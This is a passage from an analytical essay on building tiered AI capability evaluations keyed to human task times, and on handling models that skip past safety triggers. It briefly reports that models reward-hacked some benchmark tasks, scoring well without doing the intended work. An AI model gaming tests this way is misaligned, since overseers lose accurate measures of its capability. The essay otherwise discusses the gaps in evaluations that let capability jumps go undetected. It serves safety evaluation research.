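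The original design is fairly optimistic. Earlier sections gave a fuller estimate of the jump, 2.7 doublings for three-month assessments, with 1.1 for scaffolds. Using those values would make the distance 5.6 doublings and put the last trigger at 83 hours, almost the same as in the six-month row. The lowest trigger would be at two minutes, which models passed long ago, so the ladder would in effect have two triggers.

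In the last row, quadrupling the number of tasks moves the last trigger up by half a doubling, which postpones the safeguards by less than two months. This greater precision takes 26,290 more expert hours, or $2.6 million at $100 an hour. A large developer might find this cheap if the safeguards were very costly, but it would have to recruit 80 experts for nine weeks each just to time the tasks in the top tier.

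### What METR's suite took to build and run

The suite METR released in January 2026 is about the size of the nine-tier ladder, but most of its tasks are much shorter. It has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the previous suite. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those long tasks on which METR had timed people fell from 6 to 5.

A suite also needs upkeep. In the ten months between the two versions, METR removed 15 of the original tasks and revised 53, or two in five altogether. Some had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, and others were easy to reward-hack, meaning a model could get a high score without doing the intended work. METR also changed the time estimates for 26 tasks. If the nine-tier ladder needed repairs at the same rate, its owners would have to fix or discard roughly 70 tasks within about a year of building it.

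Estimates of baseline costs are rough. Rein recalled that baselines for HCAST, METR's main set of tasks, had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. The longest tasks in METR's suite at the time took people up to about ten hours, and Rein expected costs to rise steeply if tasks lasted weeks or months. In early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $5 million, for work on capability tests, including ones that take world-class experts days or more. The cost of the illustrated ladder's baselines falls within that range.

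Running the suite on a new model takes METR at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access to the model and choose a scaffold using a small development set. They then start six independent runs of each remaining task, about 1,000 runs in all. These should finish in about a day, but METR often has to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Automated searches and people then flag possible reward hacks, several reviewers check the flagged runs, and staff confirm that the model had enough tokens.

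The nine-tier ladder would need 1,080 runs, about as many as METR's suite. The three triggers alone would need 360, but testing them would take more than a third of the time, because setting up access and choosing a scaffold take just as long with fewer tiers. Two weeks fits in a quarterly schedule, although it comes out of the three months allowed for the response.

Model runs cost little compared with human baselines. Rein said models were still much cheaper than people on METR's tasks, but expected very long tasks to become expensive to run with models too.

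### The dispute over long tasks

METR's longest tasks have not kept up with the models. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Two months later, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked for many more long tasks, especially ones that take people 16 hours to five days. It called the problem easy to fix and argued that METR had the money to fix it.

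A METR employee agreed in the comments that the shortage was a real problem and that the suite could not accurately measure Claude Opus 4.6, but said that long tasks are hard to make, and not only because of the money they cost. Models had partly saturated one new task set, built with Epoch AI, before it was finished.

Another commenter said that several researcher-years had gone into measuring how long people take on the tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and that the measurements were still incomplete. The commenter expected the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length. They also expected the results to become less valid, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and unwritten knowledge.

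Evaluators can't avoid this by joining short tasks together. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them among themselves. One commenter complained that a 16-hour task in the suite was basically two eight-hour tasks joined together, and that fewer people can complete tasks as they get longer.

For tasks of up to a week, the critics have a good case that money would help. Timing one person on each of 20 40-hour tasks would take 800 expert hours, or $80,000 at the assumed rate of $100 an hour. The employee's reply is stronger for a 256-hour tier. Twenty specialists would each have to leave their normal work for six and a half weeks, and if one failed in the last week, the evaluators would have no completion time for that task.

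The post also criticised METR's very wide confidence intervals. The METR employee answered that the intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about the choice of tasks, so differences between models are generally significant. All the models take the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection lowers all their scores together. A ladder therefore measures jumps between models more precisely than the distance to a threshold.

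### Fitting one curve across the tiers

Evaluators can get more information from the same tasks by fitting a single curve to all the tiers, as METR does with its suite. Results on 128-hour tasks then help them estimate how close a model is to completing 256-hour tasks.

If evaluators know the slope of the curve, they can calculate how much information each task gives as p(1 − p). For a model at 256 hours, this is 0.25 in the top tier, 0.22 one doubling lower and 0.16 two doublings lower, falling to almost nothing in the lowest tier. The sum over the nine tiers is 0.84, so six tasks in each tier give about 5 units of information, roughly the same as 20 tasks in the top tier alone (20 × 0.25 = 5). The 54 tasks spread over nine tiers need 3,066 expert hours, while the 20 top-tier tasks need 5,120.

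The curve may have the wrong shape, in which case results on easy tasks distort the estimate for hard ones, as in METR's experiment with Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian could check how difficulty rises with human time only for tasks of up to about 30 hours, and four of the nine tiers in the illustrated ladder exceed that.

A good compromise is to keep 20 tasks in each trigger tier, count successes there to decide whether a model has passed, and use the curve only to place models between triggers. With six tasks in each of the six intermediate tiers, the ladder has 96 tasks and needs 6,888 hours, which is a quarter more time than the trigger tiers alone and a third less than nine full tiers.

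### Testing in stages

A developer can also postpone the expensive tiers until models get near them. Leaving out the 256-hour tier at first saves 5,120 hours, but the tier has to be ready before any model can reach it. If building it takes six months, the designer can repeat the original sum with six months of growth in place of the three-month response:

1.67 + 0.5 + 1.67 + 1 = 4.8 doublings

This means starting work on the tier when a model's measured time horizon first reaches about 9 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already above that in February 2026, and Cotra guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. At the trend rate, going from 100 to 256 hours would take about five months, so a developer that starts building only now would probably be late.

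Within an assessment, evaluators might likewise run a hard tier only on models that pass an easier one. This saves less, since runs are cheap, and it works only if each tier is harder than the one below for models as well as for people. Bad luck can also end the test too soon. With a pass mark of 10 out of 20 and one run at each task, a model that solves 60% of such tasks on average has a 13% chance of failing the tier.

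Evaluators can limit both dangers by trying five tasks from every higher tier, however the model did on the lower ones. A model able to solve half of a tier's tasks would solve at least one of the five 97% of the time, and one able to solve a fifth would do so 67% of the time. Any success is a reason to run the whole tier. How to use cheap tests to decide when to run expensive ones is still a research problem, and Open Philanthropy listed it among the questions it wanted to fund.

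Evaluators can stop partway through a tier without changing the result if they wait until it is certain. With a pass mark of 10 out of 20, this happens at the tenth success or the eleventh failure. A model that solves 90% of the tasks needs about 11 of them, while one that solves half needs about 17. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient testing, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit when comparing models, because two models of similar ability may need almost the full benchmark. They also warn that stopping earlier requires a statistical rule designed for repeated checks. An evaluator who keeps checking the score and stops when it seems convincing will pass or fail too many models by chance.

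### Putting tasks near the expected position

Because tasks that a model almost always passes or fails give little information, evaluators can concentrate on the tiers where they expect the next model to be. Suppose the last model measured 16 hours. A quarter's growth, combined with the largest jump and a better scaffold, could bring the next one to 72 hours. Allowing for an error of one doubling at each end gives a range of 8 to 144 hours. The designer could then drop the 1-, 2- and 4-hour tiers, but this would save only 140 hours of baseline work. Nearly all the saving comes from leaving out the 256-hour tier, which is safe only while that tier is still being built and is unlikely to be needed for any model.

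Computerised adaptive testing chooses the tasks automatically. It starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, selects the question that would add the most information at that level, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this method to select 41 questions from a bank of 5,600 common-sense questions, and the resulting ability estimates closely matched those from the full bank. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that the approach remains effective on safety benchmarks that mix very different kinds of question.

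These savings would be much smaller on a difficulty ladder, which has perhaps 100 tasks rather than thousands of short questions with many near-duplicates. Somebody has to build and time every task before an adaptive test can select it. Adaptive testing therefore reduces only the number of runs, which already cost less than preparing the tasks.

The method is also weakest at the highest difficulties, where a trigger tier is likely to be. It needs an estimate of each question's difficulty, usually from the results of earlier models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out that when a question is so hard that it doesn't distinguish between models, its estimated difficulty tends towards infinity. The computer would then have no basis for selecting a 256-hour task until some model had solved one.

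According to Ling and colleagues, methods that choose questions based on past results may do no better than random selection when a new model is much more capable than the old ones. They add that adaptive tests make comparisons harder because each model gets a different set of questions, and that waiting for each answer before choosing the next question slows the assessment down. Every model should therefore take the same trigger tasks and a few fixed tasks from each intermediate tier. Evaluators can choose the remaining tasks adaptively, and should log every task each model takes.

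### Estimating difficulty without human baselines

The most tempting way to cut costs is to have experts guess how long a task would take, as METR did for most of its longest tasks in January.

Random errors in these guesses do little harm, because METR found guesses only slightly less accurate than single timed attempts. Averaged over 20 tasks, the error is 0.35 doublings with guesses and 0.28 with timings. Replacing every baseline in the 256-hour tier with a guess would save 5,120 hours and add less than 0.1 doublings to the measurement error.

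A bias that the experts share is much more serious, because averaging does not remove it. If they all underestimate six-week projects by half, the tier is one doubling harder than its label, and models that barely pass it are one doubling more capable than the label suggests. Timing a few tasks is a weak check on this bias. A guess and a single timed attempt at the same task typically differ by about two doublings, so an estimate of the bias from five tasks has a standard error of 0.9 doublings. Five tasks would therefore reliably reveal only a bias of about 1.8 doublings or more, a factor of 3.4. Detecting a bias of one doubling would take 16 timed tasks, which in the 256-hour tier means 4,096 expert hours, or 80% of the hours that guessing saved.

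Other sources of difficulty estimates may scale better. A commenter on the April post suggested calibrating AI judges on tasks of known length, or using records of how people do real work. An AI judge would have to extrapolate from short tasks to very long ones, where nobody can yet check its answers. Records come from people who already know the project and work with colleagues, so they don't measure how long the work would take one outsider working alone.

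The designer could check for bias in experts' time estimates in less time by using a lower tier. Timing people on 16 tasks in the 32-hour tier would take 512 hours, and the designer could apply the same correction to the estimates at 256 hours. This assumes that experts misjudge six-week tasks by the same factor as four-day ones. Nobody has tested that, so the designer should keep at least another half-doubling in the measurement error for the top tier.

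## Recognising a skipped level and repairing the ladder

Signs of a skipped tier appear in the results during an assessment, so evaluators can start repairing the ladder before they know exactly what the model can do.

### The signs, in the order they appear

The pass counts come in first. If a model passes two trigger tiers that no earlier model had passed, the developer loses the time it had planned between the two responses. This happened on the invented insider-threat ladder in September. If the two tiers are intermediate rather than trigger tiers, the result is normal on a closely spaced ladder and needs no repair.

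Evaluators then fit a curve and look at its error band. METR's band for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the ladder with triggers at 1, 16 and 256 hours, that band doesn't show whether the model has passed the 16-hour trigger. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that one task more or less could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours, which are 1.3 doublings apart.

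Lee also explains that saturation looks different on this scale because a time horizon has no maximum. The best models bunch together near the top of a test with a percentage score, but on a time horizon the band widens upwards instead. The estimate may also be too high. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in the human times could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

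The next check is how many tiers the model still fails. If it fails only the last one, evaluators can still place it on the ladder, but the next model may pass everything, and by then it is late to start building harder tiers. METR (2025) was already building longer tasks in November 2025, and its much longer suite came out a year later. At 3.6 months per doubling, models gain 3.3 doublings in a year. If tiers are one doubling apart and take a year to build, work has to start while the latest model still fails the top five. Four would not always be enough, because if the model is about to pass the lowest of them, a year's gain would take it past all four.

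The last check compares the result with a forecast made beforehand. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic forecast internally, before each training run, how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. A forecast for one distant date is hard to check early. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80th percentile of 40 hours for the end of the year. Steady growth from Opus 4.5 to that figure would have reached about 8 hours by February, when METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, 0.6 doublings above an already fast path. But the low end of the measurement's uncertainty band, 5.3 hours, would not have been surprising, so a result outside the forecast is much stronger evidence when that band is narrow.

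### METR's 16-hour ceiling

METR's suite has no trigger tiers, but the other signs all appeared in its results in 2026. By February, METR considered the January suite nearly saturated. On 8 May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the result had a lower bound but no useful upper bound. The same page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a measurement.

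The longer suite arrived on 20 November, 196 days after the notice. At the trend rate, leading models would have improved by 1.8 doublings, or 3.5x, in that time. A developer that tested every three months with the old suite would have completed two assessments without finding an upper limit on its best model's capability.

The new suite could again measure where the leading models stand on work that a computer can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, these models are 1.3 doublings above the 16-hour trigger and 2.7 doublings below the 256-hour trigger.

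The suite was much less informative about judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. Newsroom America also describes a task in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If every model fails a task, evaluators learn only that the models are somewhere below it. This is the same problem as saturation, but at the bottom of the ladder, and it matters for automated AI research because deciding what to study is part of the job. Easier judgement tasks, such as finding the flaw in somebody else's evaluation, would help.

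Adding longer tasks may also stop working at some point. Cotra points out that people can usually split a month-long project into parts, while a one-hour task is nearly impossible to split. If agents could also split long projects, a model that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size. It would then pass several tiers above 80 hours at about the same time, however carefully the designer had spaced them. Cotra doubts that splitting will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

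### MirrorCode and the time it takes to extend a ladder

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, contains 25 programs that a model has to rebuild without seeing the source code. The rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees. Epoch AI believes the most complex programs would take a human engineer months to rebuild.

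A METR employee said in the April discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that models seemed to have partly saturated MirrorCode during its development. Rein (2026) announced preliminary results in *MirrorCode* on 10 April, by which time Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit. The full benchmark followed in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Opus 4.7 rebuilt the same toolkit in 14 hours for $251, although even the best versions failed one of 2,001 tests.

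The benchmark still had headroom at the top. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. But tasks this long slow down the assessment. One run on one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600, and a designer has to include those days when estimating R, the growth during the response.

Such tasks are hard to place on a ladder. Epoch AI estimates that the toolkit would take a person 2 to 17 weeks (80 to 680 hours), a range of 3.1 doublings. Even the low end is 2.7 doublings above the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6. An evaluator who added MirrorCode to the top of METR's suite could have recorded a large jump even though the model had not changed.

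The type of task probably explains much of this difference. The METR employee called MirrorCode less representative of the tasks in METR's suite, and Cotra thought agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software work. Models may also have memorised some of the original programs, which are open source. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models had rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and had failed on some they seemed to have memorised, but it could not rule out that memorisation helped. Evaluators should therefore run a new tier on models whose position they already know before relying on it.

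### Finding out when models passed the missed tiers

The repair starts with older models and saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model from partway through its training. Suppose the developer in the insider-threat example saved a checkpoint each month while training the September model, and now adds a tier at 3 doublings, between tiers 3 and 4. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of ten, with five needed to pass.

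| Version | Tier 3 (trigger) | New tier | Tier 4 (trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| June checkpoint | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| July checkpoint | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| August checkpoint | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| September model | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The model passed tier 3 by July and tier 4 only in September. Monthly tests during training would have given the developer two months to build safeguards, so a shorter interval would fix the problem here. If all three checkpoints had failed both tiers, the gain would have come after August, perhaps from the last stage of fine-tuning. The developer would then need a test between fine-tuning stages, or a wider buffer. If even closely spaced checkpoints pass both tiers together, precursors may give no warning, and a shorter interval won't help.

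Unfinished models tend to score too low, which makes a pass appear to come later in training than it did. For this reason, Anthropic's 2023 policy included fine-tuning for mid-training tests. The developer should give every checkpoint similar fine-tuning and use the same scaffold throughout. Otherwise the comparison mixes gains from training with gains from better tools.

Outside evaluators have a harder job because they may no longer have access to the old models. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some had been too far behind the leaders at release to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR had run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks, using its old software, before those models were withdrawn.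 Other evaluators can do the same by running draft tiers on any model that is about to be withdrawn.

### Re-estimating the largest jump

New tasks also change the measured positions of old models, as a selection of METR's results shows.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% | −1.2 |
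| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% | +0.1 |

GPT-5 was 4.0 doublings above the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 5.9 doublings above it on the new one, although neither model had changed. METR attributed the revisions mainly to the different tasks and random noise, and thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

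The largest revision, to the figure for the November 2023 GPT-4, matters less than its size suggests because both the old and new figures lie between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in that range were hardly any more difficult for models, so a small change in the score can move the horizon a long way. The revision to GPT-5's figure matters more for a ladder in use today, because it lies in a range where difficulty does rise with task length.

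The new suite also changed which releases looked unusual. On the old suite, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was 1.1 doublings, about 0.4 above the trend since 2023. On the new suite it was 0.6 doublings, slightly below the trend. A designer who used the new tasks but kept the old list of departures from the trend would have allowed for a jump that didn't appear on the new suite. After any change of tasks, the designer has to recalculate the trend and every past departure on the new suite, leaving out models that nobody can re-run.

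If the largest jump is half a doubling bigger than the designer allowed for, the designer can either move the last trigger down by half a doubling or shorten the interval between tests by about 1.8 months, at 3.6 months per doubling. A shorter interval is practical for a developer that tests every six months, but one that tests every three months would have to test about every five weeks. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks each, so moving the trigger is usually the better option.

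### What developers have promised to do after an overshoot

These repairs take months, and the developer has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. Anthropic's 2023 policy set out the responses in advance. Its main cases, apart from a test that turned out to be too cautious, were these:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The model passes the warning-sign tests and stronger security is ready | Activate the security before training continues |
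| Security is not ready and the model is close to the next safety level | Stop training until that level is defined and its security is in place |
| The model has already passed the next level during training | Lock down access to the model, call in the chief executive and security chief, and decide whether to delete it |
| A released model can pass the tests after all, because earlier testing was too weak | Stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks |

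Anthropic also promised to write a detailed post-mortem after an overshoot and then change its policy, for example by testing more often or more thoroughly. An emergency with a released model would have led to the same kind of review. The company expected that the safety buffer would make it rarely necessary to withdraw a released model, which was optimistic because planned growth between tests could use up all but a factor of 1.5 of the buffer.

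The policy's warning-sign tests were easier than the dangerous level, so a pass didn't show whether a model was just below that level or well beyond it. The policy left that to an analysis after the pass, with training paused. A tier above the threshold would have made the decision quicker.

Current policies mostly specify how developers must investigate and report a surprise, and leave more of the response to their judgement. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when safeguards are not ready, and Google's response plan may consist only of moving the alert threshold.

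Outside review can make up for some of this, although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of its research. METR still had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

The 2023 rule of locking down first and analysing afterwards is worth restoring, because a theft is irreversible, while a two-week restriction on access causes little disruption and is easy to lift.

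### Assuming the worst

Until evaluators know which tier the model has reached, the safest rule is to treat it as past the next trigger tier. But surprises are common. Suppose a developer tests four times a year and counts any result above the 80th percentile of its forecast as a surprise. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, one assessment in five would produce a surprise, or nearly one a year. If forecasts are too low, as they often have been, surprises will be more frequent. The developer would then be acting on assumptions most of the time, the ladder would have little influence on its decisions, and staff would learn to ignore the alarms.

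Cotra's forecasts show that people can overcorrect after a surprise. After the surprise in February, Cotra guessed over 100 hours for the end of 2026. In November, leading models measured about a working week on the longer suite, close to the 80th percentile of the original forecast. The tasks are different and the year isn't over, but a developer that had planned for 100 hours would probably have acted too early.

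The objection is strong against a rule with no limit, but a designer can calculate a limit by taking the upper end of the error band for the last model the ladder could locate reasonably well and adding the largest jump expected since then. For Mythos Preview, that earlier model is Opus 4.5, whose band ended at 12 hours. METR published the two measurements 140 days apart. Growth at twice the trend rate would give 2.5 doublings over that period, and allowing half a doubling for better scaffolds brings the total to 3, which puts the limit at about 100 hours.

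With triggers at 1, 16 and 256 hours, the developer should therefore have treated Mythos Preview as past the 16-hour trigger in May, but not the 256-hour one. The November results for newer models are consistent with that limit. If the designer had started from the 66-hour upper end for Opus 4.6, the same allowances would have given a limit of about 250 hours, just below the 256-hour trigger, although only 77 days separated the two measurements. An imprecise measurement of one model can therefore force a much more cautious assumption about the next.

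The developer can also make the rule less burdensome by defining a surprise more strictly. If a surprise is a result above the forecast's 95th percentile, a calibrated forecaster who tests quarterly would have one about every five years. This stricter threshold is reasonable when the model still fails a tier well below the next trigger, because that failure shows directly that the model has not reached the trigger. If no such tier exists, the developer should assume the worst without waiting for a surprise.

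A provisional alarm need not delay a release by more than a few months, either. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and GPT-6 Astra was public by November, though that doesn't show that the release was safe.

How long the assumption lasts depends mostly on whether the next tier already exists. If it does, evaluators can test the model on it in a few weeks. If not, the developer may have to keep the precautions in force for more than six months, as long as METR's readers had to wait in 2026. The rule therefore burdens developers most when they have no next tier ready, which gives them a good reason to build it early.
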